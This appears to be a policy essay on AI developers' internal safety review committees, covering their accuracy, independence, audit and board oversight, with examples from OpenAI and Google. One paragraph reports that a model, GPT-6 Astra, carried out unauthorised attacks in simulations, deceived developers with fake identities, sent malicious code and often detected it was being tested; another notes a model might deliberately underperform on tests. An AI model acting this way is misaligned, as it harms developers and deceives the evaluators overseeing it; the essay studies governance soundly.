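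In general, if *q* is the share of submissions that are adequate, *a* the chance that the committee approves an adequate one and *b* the chance that it approves an inadequate one, then:

approval rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Outsiders most want to know *b*, but they can't work it out from the approval rate alone. A low rate would also be hard to interpret, because it might come from a strict committee or from a company whose staff submit poor work and leave the committee to find the faults.

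The number of published decisions is also small. If a committee had reviewed 20 models and refused none, its underlying refusal rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats each review as a separate judgement. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, OpenAI applied the safeguards it had already described for the earlier GPT-5.6 release. Twenty approvals that rely on much the same safeguards may amount to only a few independent tests of the committee.

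Other figures would do more to distinguish the two committees:

| Figure | If the committee approves almost anything | If staff meet its standards in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted flaws that reviewers catch | Few | Most |
| Approved cases that outside experts would have refused, judging the same papers | Many | Few |
| Safeguards that staff strengthen before submission, with the committee's standards as the recorded reason | Few | Many |
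| Models that staff delay or withdraw before submission for the same reason | Few | More |
| Approved models that later need urgent new safeguards | More | Fewer, for models of similar ability |

The first is the most direct way to estimate *b*. A company could take an old Safeguards Report, remove a crucial test or add a faulty calculation, and see whether the reviewers noticed. This would work only if the reviewers didn't know which cases were tests. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags. Safety committees handle far fewer cases, so a reliable estimate might take several years.

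Although later problems are easier to count, it is harder to tell what they show about a committee's decision. On 28 September 2026, as Jackson recounts, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model had created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI had released Astra less than four weeks earlier, describing it as better aligned than its predecessor. The findings are a reason to re-examine the evidence the group received, but they don't prove that the group was careless. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, and the group's members may have known about the risk and relied on monitoring to contain it.

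Companies could also publish how often leadership overruled the committee, which would help readers judge whether its advice affects decisions. Zero could mean that leadership respects the committee or that members recommend only what leadership already wants, so it would help to publish the ratings staff first proposed as well. Companies could release these figures as annual totals without naming unreleased models or describing their weaknesses. With only a few reviews a year, employees and journalists might still guess which model a refusal concerned, so totals covering two or three years might be safer.

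## Judgement by committee compared with judgement by a team

A committee takes up senior people's time and can delay a launch, so it's worth having only if it judges better than the team that tested the model. People usually argue that it does on three grounds: a release decision needs several kinds of expertise, people who pool their expertise judge better than they would alone, and reviewers who didn't do the work notice what the team missed. All three are partly true, but a good safety team can answer each of them.

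### What a committee adds and what a team can do without it

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A biologist can judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. A security specialist can estimate how long an attacker would need to get past the model's refusals, a product manager knows which tools the model will have next month, and a lawyer knows what the company has promised regulators. Few people could cover all four subjects, but a committee can bring together people who each know one of them.

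A team can hire its own biologists and security specialists, who work on the problem every day, while a committee member might spend two hours on the papers before a meeting. That's enough time for a lawyer to check the company's promises, but not to find out whether the testers drew out everything the model can do. A team also keeps working after the launch, when users find new jailbreaks, while a committee has to wait for someone to bring the case back. The argument that a committee brings in more expertise is therefore stronger for knowledge that only other departments have than for the technical question of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

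Pooling judgements can also produce a worse answer than the best member would give alone. If a committee has one expert who is right 90% of the time and four other members who are each right 60% of the time, and they judge independently, a majority vote will be right only about 79% of the time. The company would do better to ask only the expert. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to vote, and its chair can follow the expert. But the chair has to know who the expert is, which isn't obvious when a biologist and a security specialist disagree about how much a jailbreak matters.

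A committee's outside perspective is the advantage that a team finds hardest to match. Staff who have spent months building a test tend to trust it, and an outsider may be the one who asks why every attempt ended after ten minutes. A team can get some of this benefit by asking one member to attack the others' work, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs propose. The team also has direct access to the model. A tester who sees a strange answer can investigate it the same afternoon, whereas a committee has to request another experiment and wait for the results. If the testers didn't think the answer was worth including in their report, the committee won't hear about it.

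Finally, a team has a manager who is responsible if nobody ran an important test. Committee members share that responsibility, so each may feel it less strongly.

### Five reviewers and one report

The mathematical argument for pooling judgement goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting on a question with one right answer. If the members are equally likely to be right, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right more often than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%.

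Take five independent reviewers who each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The committee is right about 84% of the time, a large improvement on 70%.

But reviewers who all rely on the same Safeguards Report aren't independent. Suppose the report is sound in 80% of cases, and each reviewer is right 85% of the time when it is. In the other 20% of cases, the report omits something crucial and every reviewer is wrong. The majority is right about 97% of the time when the report is sound, so overall it is right 0.8 × 0.973 = 78% of the time, compared with 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% for a single reviewer. Each of these reviewers is almost as good as the independent ones, but a committee improves on them much less because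 they tend to be wrong about the same cases.

| Number of reviewers | Majority right, if reviewers are independent | Majority right, if all rely on one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68% |
| 3 | 78% | 75% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | just under 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | just under 80% |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the second committee's accuracy above 80%, because they are all wrong whenever the report is unsound. Improving the report helps much more. If someone checked it and caught half of the crucial omissions, it would be sound 90% of the time and the five reviewers would be right about 88% of the time. A single reviewer with a report that was sound 92% of the time would be right as often as five reviewers with the original report.

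A stricter voting rule wouldn't solve the problem either. If all five independent reviewers had to agree before a launch, they would approve only about one in 400 unsafe models, but also only about one in six safe ones. And if the report hid a model's danger, all five would still approve it.

The example exaggerates how helpless reviewers are. An experienced member may notice that a result looks too good, and a flawed report may mislead only some of the committee. Besides reading the same report, however, real reviewers work for the same company, use the same threat models and may hear the chair's opinion before forming their own. Most committees probably fall between the two columns.

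The theorem also implies that a committee can be less accurate than a single reviewer. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five will be right about 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further. This could happen on a question where the obvious reading of the evidence is wrong, for example because a model has deliberately done badly on a test.

### What groups do with information that only one member has

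Committee members often have information that the others lack, such as the product manager's knowledge of a coming feature, but experiments on groups suggest that they often don't mention it.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the best-known experiment. Groups of four university students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, while all three had four bad points. In some groups, every student read the full profiles. In the others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, which differed between students. Together, the members of these groups still had all the information they needed, and the researchers had warned everyone that members might know different things.

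Of the 18 groups with full profiles, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Psychologists call dividing the information in this way a hidden profile, because members can see the best option only by combining what they know. Discussion did little to reveal the best option, and in groups whose information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

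Stasser and Titus tested whether initial disagreement would make a group look harder at the evidence by giving two members of some groups information that favoured B and the other two information that favoured C. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% when everyone's information favoured B, a difference that could be due to chance. The seven groups that chose A all included at least two people who had preferred it from the beginning. A lone dissenter on a safety committee may therefore have little chance of persuading the others, even with better information.

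The students had no reason to care who won, but paying people to choose well doesn't seem to help. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each characteristic a numerical rating and paid participants for choosing the best candidate. Groups still picked the best one less often than they would have by guessing. The main problem was memory. When someone misremembered a fact everyone had read, the others could correct it, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact only one person had seen.

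The bias towards discussing information that members already have in common is well established. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis covered 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years, and the evidence suggests that the bias gets worse in larger groups. Another meta-analysis found that groups shared more information when discussions were structured and when the task had an answer they could show to be correct. They shared less when members were more different from one another. This is a difficulty for safety committees, which choose members from different departments because they know different things.

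Safety committees have some advantages over the students, who had to hand back the profiles before their discussion. Committee members can keep the papers in front of them, and some of them have worked together for years. When they discuss the contents of a Safeguards Report, they are closer to the groups with full profiles.

But the report also gives them a lot of shared information to talk about, which may crowd out discussion of what only one member knows. The question of whether a residual risk is acceptable also has no demonstrably correct answer. A simple precaution would be to ask each member to write down, before the meeting, anything relevant that isn't in the report. The chair could then go through the answers before anyone gives an opinion on the launch.

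The evidence on shared responsibility is older and harder to apply. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One of the speakers, whose voice was a recording, then appeared to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this effect diffusion of responsibility.

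When five committee members receive a long report, each may assume that somebody better qualified has checked the statistics. The chair could prevent this by making one member responsible for each part of the evidence, which would give the committee some of the clear ownership that a team has. The figures on bystanders in an emergency can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer will skip an appendix, because reviewing models is the members' job and they can see what their colleagues are doing.

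### The same study before several ethics committees

Research ethics committees resemble AI developers' review committees more closely than groups of students do. Their members have different kinds of expertise, review other people's plans from written documents, and can ask for changes or refuse approval. Researchers in England have also compared how different committees handle the same application, which nobody can do at an AI developer with only one committee.

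Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same proposal to 12 committees whose members didn't know about the experiment. The proposed trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. Its most controversial feature was opt-out consent, under which babies would take part unless their parents objected. Nine committees approved the trial, and the other three rejected it because of the consent procedure.

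Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two similar exercises, but these committees knew they were taking part.

| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Separate issues raised | Issues raised by at least half the committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 130 | 8 |
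| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 87 | 14 |

Two of the 15 committees picked at random would have reached different opinions about half the time. For the sleep boxes, the figure is about 40%. The minutes of the herbal medicine exercise also did not make clear why some committees refused outright when others only asked for changes.

These figures probably overstate how inconsistent the committees would normally be. A provisional opinion isn't approval, so the two opinions are closer than they sound. Many of the issues were small points about forms and information sheets. The committees also couldn't question the researchers, who might have settled some of their concerns in a few minutes.

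Some disagreement is reasonable too. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, which discusses the American equivalent of these committees, argues that variation should be expected because the problems are ethical. A safety committee also faces some ethical questions, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful product, alongside factual ones, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a browser.

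A committee's recommendation to an AI developer may depend a good deal on who was on the committee that year. A company could measure this by giving an old Safeguards Report to two separate panels and comparing their recommendations. If the panels often disagreed, the company would have reason to define "sufficient" safeguards more precisely, or at least to treat a narrow recommendation as less than certain.

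The feeding trial also shows how much a committee's judgement can change when it talks with the researchers. One committee objected to the short, two-page information sheet for parents, then accepted it when the researchers cited evidence that people understand longer ones less well. Nine committees raised concerns about opt-out consent. The researchers kept it and defended it, and six of the nine approved the trial. Those six may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have given in to people who knew the subject better and wouldn't change their position. A safety committee that questions a team of specialists will often be in the same situation.

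### How often a regulator follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its outside advisory committees roughly the power that OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group. The committees vote on questions such as whether a drug should go on sale, and the agency makes the decision. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The agency departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee had recommended.

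A later study seems to contradict this. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of 298 committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. When it disagreed about a new drug, it usually approved one that the committee had voted against.

The main reason for the difference is how long the researchers waited. One year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs that committees supported and had approved eight of the 66 that they opposed, so it looked stricter than its advisers. By November 2022, only five of the supported drugs were still unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 of the opposed ones. These later figures leave out votes that a second meeting had replaced. Among the drugs that eventually won approval, the median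 wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

New evidence may have justified many of the later approvals, so they don't necessarily show that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency usually didn't ask the committee to look at that evidence. An AI company could also skip a second review if its committee found a model's safeguards insufficient and staff then improved them. The committee's objection would seem to have led to a solution, even though its members had never seen the improved safeguards. A committee needs to know who will confirm that the company has met its conditions.

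The FDA's caution in the first year is unlikely to carry over to AI companies. The agency employs its own scientists to review new drugs, and the public will blame it if it approves a dangerous one. Unlike the FDA, an AI company loses sales while it waits, so its chief executive has more reason to launch earlier than advised.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's recommendation when the committee was divided. The same is probably true at AI developers. A split committee gives a decision-maker more room to choose, which is a reason to tell the chief executive how many members disagreed and why.

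Daval and colleagues also found that the FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. The agency kept following the advice it received but asked for less of it. A company could likewise follow every recommendation its committee made and still reduce the committee's influence by sending it fewer cases.

The FDA fills gaps in expertise on its advisory committees by appointing temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings at which about half of the voting members were temporary. The Safety Advisory Group can already ask outside experts for their opinion, but a temporary member would also take part in the discussion. That would help with an unusual case, such as a model whose main risk comes from a branch of chemistry that none of the regular members know.

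### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A committee can't judge much better than its evidence allows, so changes to the team that produces the evidence may matter more than changes to the committee. OpenAI's Preparedness team is the best recent example, although the company and the press disagree about what happened to it.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. It wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. In its denial, OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

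Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised for it in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. But the Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Constantin pointed out that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

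Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which is hard to settle from outside. OpenAI's description is fair if they share staff, tools and a weekly meeting, but "disbanded" is nearly right if they work in separate groups and share only a distant superior.

This wouldn't be the first time OpenAI had divided the work. In April 2025, after an earlier head of preparedness stepped down, a spokesperson said several teams were handling it. By December the company was advertising for one person to lead it again, and its governance framework of May 2026 still mentioned a head of preparedness.

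There is no public evidence that the latest change weakened any particular review. OpenAI published detailed results on Astra's hacking abilities about five weeks after the reported break-up, so the testing continued. Specialist leaders may have improved the testing, because a cybersecurity researcher who runs all the hacking tests is likely to know more about them than a general head of preparedness. The Safety Advisory Group could also benefit from hearing three leaders disagree, since a single head might have settled the disagreement before writing the Capabilities Report.

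When each leader reports on one subject, the committee can miss risks that involve more than one. Suppose a new model is good at hacking and fairly good at AI research, but below the Critical level in both. The cybersecurity leader reports that the model can't break into well-protected systems without help. The self-improvement leader reports that it can't do much without a large amount of computing power. Neither considers whether it could break into a poorly protected data centre and use the computers there. Both reports are correct, but the committee learns about the combined risk only if a member happens to think of it. The hidden-profile experiments give little reason to expect that one will.

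Separate leaders may also apply different standards. One might test a model for three weeks with the best available tools, while another tests for three days with tools from the previous release. If both write "below High", the committee could easily treat the two findings as equally reliable. A single team leader would be more likely to notice the difference and ask for more testing.

A launch is safe only if the company has judged every serious risk correctly. If three separate teams each report on a different risk, each report is sound 90% of the time, and the teams' mistakes are independent, all three reports will be sound only 73% of the time (0.9³). A single team with a common method might make its mistakes on all three risks at once, in which case all three reports would be sound closer to 90% of the time. Independence helps when several people judge the same question, but not when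 a decision depends on correct answers to several different questions. However, the single team's failures would be much broader.

Jain could bring the three subjects together, because all three leaders report to the same office. But a head of safety has many other duties, and somebody needs enough time to read the full results and compare them. OpenAI can choose that person, since its framework doesn't assign the Capabilities Report to anyone.

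If OpenAI keeps separate leaders, it could make one person responsible for the whole report and require a section on how abilities in different subjects might combine. That person would need the authority to send back a weak section, but wouldn't have to manage the three leaders. Without such a person, the Safety Advisory Group will have to put the evidence together itself, and its members will lose the independence that made them useful as reviewers.

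## Independence from the people whose plans are reviewed

To be independent of a project, a reviewer needs enough information to find its faults and enough security to report them. Most safety committee members are employees, so the company whose plans they judge also pays, promotes and can dismiss them. They can still be partly independent, but this depends on several separate arrangements, and a company may get some right and others wrong.

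### The parts of independence

Suppose a committee member thinks a model due out next week needs another month of work. If an executive can remove the member from the committee at any time, the member has a reason to keep quiet. A short term has a similar effect, because the member needs the goodwill of whoever decides on renewals. The member also has an ordinary job, and if the manager who sets their goals is responsible for the launch, the member is reviewing their own boss's plan.

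Committee members can also face financial pressure not to object, since employees of AI companies often hold shares. If a member has $2 million in shares and a delay would lower the price by 2%, a successful objection would cost the member $40,000. A company can't easily remove that interest, but it can avoid tying members' bonuses to launch dates.

Even a member who is unafraid to object needs evidence, which requires access to the underlying results as well as the project team's report. If the executive in charge rejects the objection, the matter ends there unless the member has a right to take it to the board of directors. Afterwards, the member needs protection against retaliation, such as a poor performance review or a sudden transfer.

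Publishing members' names lets outsiders notice if someone who objected has left. It also exposes members to public pressure, as Google found with its external council in 2019.

| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Chief executive or delegate | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
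| Who can remove them mid-term | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Length of term | One year, renewable | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who receives its advice | Chief executive or delegate | Research and product teams | Undisclosed | Not applicable, as it approves releases |
| Members' own managers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Rules on pay and equity | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
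| Access to raw evidence | Receives reports and can request deeper tests; access to raw data undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Right to reach the board | No published right, though the board can demand reports | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Protection after dissent | Nothing specific to members; any employee can report a breach | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
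| Named members | One chair, as of April 2025 | Two chairs | Its leader | None |

OpenAI publishes some rules but hardly any names. Google does name a few people, though it publishes very little about its rules. Either company may have good internal protections it hasn't disclosed.

It also matters whether a company's own employees know who works on safety. In *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a former OpenAI employee complained that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety or who was working on it. A spokesperson told the same reporter that Sandhini Agarwal, then the group's chair, was in effect running all of OpenAI's governance work, including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. Someone with that job will know the evidence very well, but may judge safeguards they helped to choose.

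### Who should choose the members?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) contains the most detailed proposals. It defines an ethics board as any group meant to promote ethical behaviour at a company, whether its members are employees or outsiders. It suggests that a special formation committee will often be the best way to choose the first members. The board would then choose its own new members, so that the company couldn't gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. Members couldn't be removed for their decisions on the substance of a case.

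Letting members of OpenAI's review group choose their own successors would take appointments away from the chief executive, who also decides whether to accept the group's advice. This change would do the most for the group's independence, and it wouldn't give the group a veto. The drawback is that members may choose people who agree with them.

Terms could also be longer. Members of OpenAI's group have to think about reappointment every year, while members of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms and can renew twice.

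Outside members can resign in protest more easily than employees can. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. In 2022 the company announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its 11 members resigned. They could do this because none of them depended on Axon for a living. An employee who left a safety committee in protest would have to either keep working for the company or give up a career there.

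Employees on an ethics board get information more easily and understand how the company works, so Schuett and colleagues don't conclude that every board should consist of outsiders. But senior management can disband an internal board, and its members find it harder to openly oppose a profitable plan and have less protection if they do. Either kind of board would benefit from rules that members with a conflict of interest abstain and that the board can call its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. A more independent board might make this worse, since staff would trust it more.

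### Internal auditors behind the committee

A company could instead accept that its committee will never be fully independent and have someone else check the committee. Most listed companies already divide risk management this way under the Three Lines Model, which Jonas Schuett applied to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Staff in the first line provide the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. Staff in the second line give them expert advice, but also monitor and challenge them. The third line consists of internal auditors, who check whether the whole arrangement works and report directly to the board.

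OpenAI's researchers and product managers would be in the first line and its Safety Advisory Group in the second. The group could then work closely with management, as long as the auditors remained independent of management.

According to Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, internal auditors could find weak practices that managers have missed, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. But auditors slow work down, can only find problems they are able to recognise, and may come under management's influence. Research on other companies links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This only modestly supports using it at AI developers, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

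*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal auditors would examine. They could check the tests of a model's dangerous abilities, but this requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly. Auditing the company's governance, including its safety committees and its rules for overriding them, is cheaper and stays useful for longer. The paper found little evidence that, as of December 2025, anyone outside the companies was checking their governance.

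An auditor of the Safety Advisory Group might check, for its last ten recommendations, whether members received every report in time, whether the chair passed on disagreements, and whether staff met the group's conditions. Most of this requires no knowledge of biology or hacking. The audit would show whether management had let the group do its job, but not whether the group's technical judgements were right.

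Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit might cover three models that had already been released. They discuss quicker reviews for urgent questions. They also weigh independence against secrecy, because hiring an outside firm makes the audit less dependent on management but gives more people access to sensitive information. Their compromise is a chief auditor on the staff who brings in outside specialists and controls how much each one sees.

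### Insiders with authority, and the loss of Columbia

Independence can also make a reviewer less effective. The people who run a project know which test was rushed and which engineer to ask about it. An independent reviewer may hear about a fault weeks later and then have to persuade the project team to fix it. Schuett and colleagues partly agree, and expect senior people to get information and influence decisions more easily, which matters most on a board that can only advise.

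NASA's last flight of the space shuttle Columbia is a useful test because safety staff, expert engineers and managers with authority all dealt with the same problem. During the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but none led to any pictures. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

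The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Safety staff had attended the meetings about the strike but hadn't raised independent questions. They depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and couldn't carry out their own detailed analyses, so the programme's engineers nearly always had more information in an argument. Managers also wouldn't seek pictures until the engineers showed that the shuttle was in danger, but the engineers needed the pictures to show that. Some engineers told investigators they hadn't pressed harder because they feared ridicule.

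This counts heavily against leaving safety to the people in charge. The shuttle's managers had the authority to get the pictures, but they had a schedule to keep. The engineers who understood the problem best were insiders too, and managers didn't act on their concerns. But the findings support part of the case for insiders. NASA's safety staff would have achieved little with a separate budget alone, because they lacked the technical means to challenge the programme's analysis.

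The investigators therefore recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a committee with its own testers, a budget from outside the product group, and the power to approve or refuse exceptions to the safety framework.

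The Columbia accident shows that safety staff can attend every meeting and still make no difference, but a single accident can't settle the question of independence. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions without losing a crew between the Challenger disaster of 1986 and Columbia, and nobody investigated those flights as thoroughly to see how often safety staff had prevented a mistake. Safety is also easier to define for a shuttle than for a general-purpose model.

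### Google moves its responsibility team

In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports fears that the team would lose access.

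The move could make the team more independent in one respect, because the team would no longer work under the people who build Gemini. The Columbia investigators wanted this kind of separation. But global affairs staff have to defend Google to lawmakers, and they may not welcome a written warning about a planned model if a court or parliamentary committee might later read it.

Access to information is the more serious worry. Reviewers who work alongside researchers can hear about a surprising result while a model is still in training, while reviewers in another part of the company may not hear about it until someone decides to send them the papers.

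The team's move could affect both of Google DeepMind's safety councils. Helen King, who co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, is the vice-president for responsibility, so the team is presumably King's. If King moved with it and remained co-chair, the council now has one chair inside Google DeepMind and one outside, which might even help it. If King stepped down as co-chair, the council lost its closest link to the people who assess risks.

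A responsibility team ran the AGI Safety Council's operations in 2024. If that job was part of the move, the move would affect the council too, and Shane Legg could be leading a council whose agenda and papers come from another department.

The internal concerns show what staff feared but don't establish what happened next. The best way to find out would be to check whether the team still sees new models as early as it did in July and whether it can still ask for more tests.

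### The letter from three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. On 8 October the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

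Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information about new OpenAI models that might be harder to monitor, and say the resulting article damaged their work. They believe they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported this. In the letter, the three also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

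OpenAI gave Korbak, Balesni and Wang different reasons for firing them, by their own accounts. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang of opening an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

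CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models easy to monitor and giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who speak up.

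The main disagreement is about whether there was a clear rule to break. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies clear. Both could be right if a general rule on confidential information already existed but nobody had worked out how it applied to METR. Wang's case depends instead on what happened with one inbox.

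There is some evidence against the simplest version of the retaliation claim. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that year on pacing AI development, so most people evidently didn't lose their jobs for calling for caution. But the three had done more than sign a petition, and two of them had worked closely with outsiders on an investigation that embarrassed the company.

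None of the three bodies appears to have answered the letter in public. The Safety Advisory Group was badly placed to do so because its published duties concern models and safeguards, not dismissals, and its members work for the company they would have had to criticise. Any members who had doubts about the dismissals had the same reasons for caution as other staff.

The dismissals could affect the group's work even if OpenAI was right to make them. The group's members rely on researchers to report awkward results, and sometimes on outside evaluators for a second opinion. Researchers who don't know which conversations are allowed may talk less. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which OpenAI could do without discussing anyone's dismissal.

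The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee don't work under the company's executives, so they could read the investigation file, interview both sides and tell staff whether OpenAI had applied a rule that existed in writing before the dismissals. The company wouldn't have to publish the sensitive information.

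## Boards, laws and outside assessors above the committee

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. Regulators and outside assessors can also check what happens inside a developer, though they tend to learn of decisions later and have less power to stop a release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

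OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training a new frontier model. The board named four directors to lead it, including Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to supervise the company he ran as chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

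That changed in September 2024, when Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The members named in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) were all directors from outside management. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. It still relied on management for much of its information, because company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases.

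In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which OpenAI's nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) give the committee much the same position:

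- It belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.
- It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would stop it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
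- The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

The power to act below the thresholds matters because the Preparedness Framework covers only a few kinds of severe harm. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. The Safety Advisory Group has no published role in dealing with mental health harms from chatbots.

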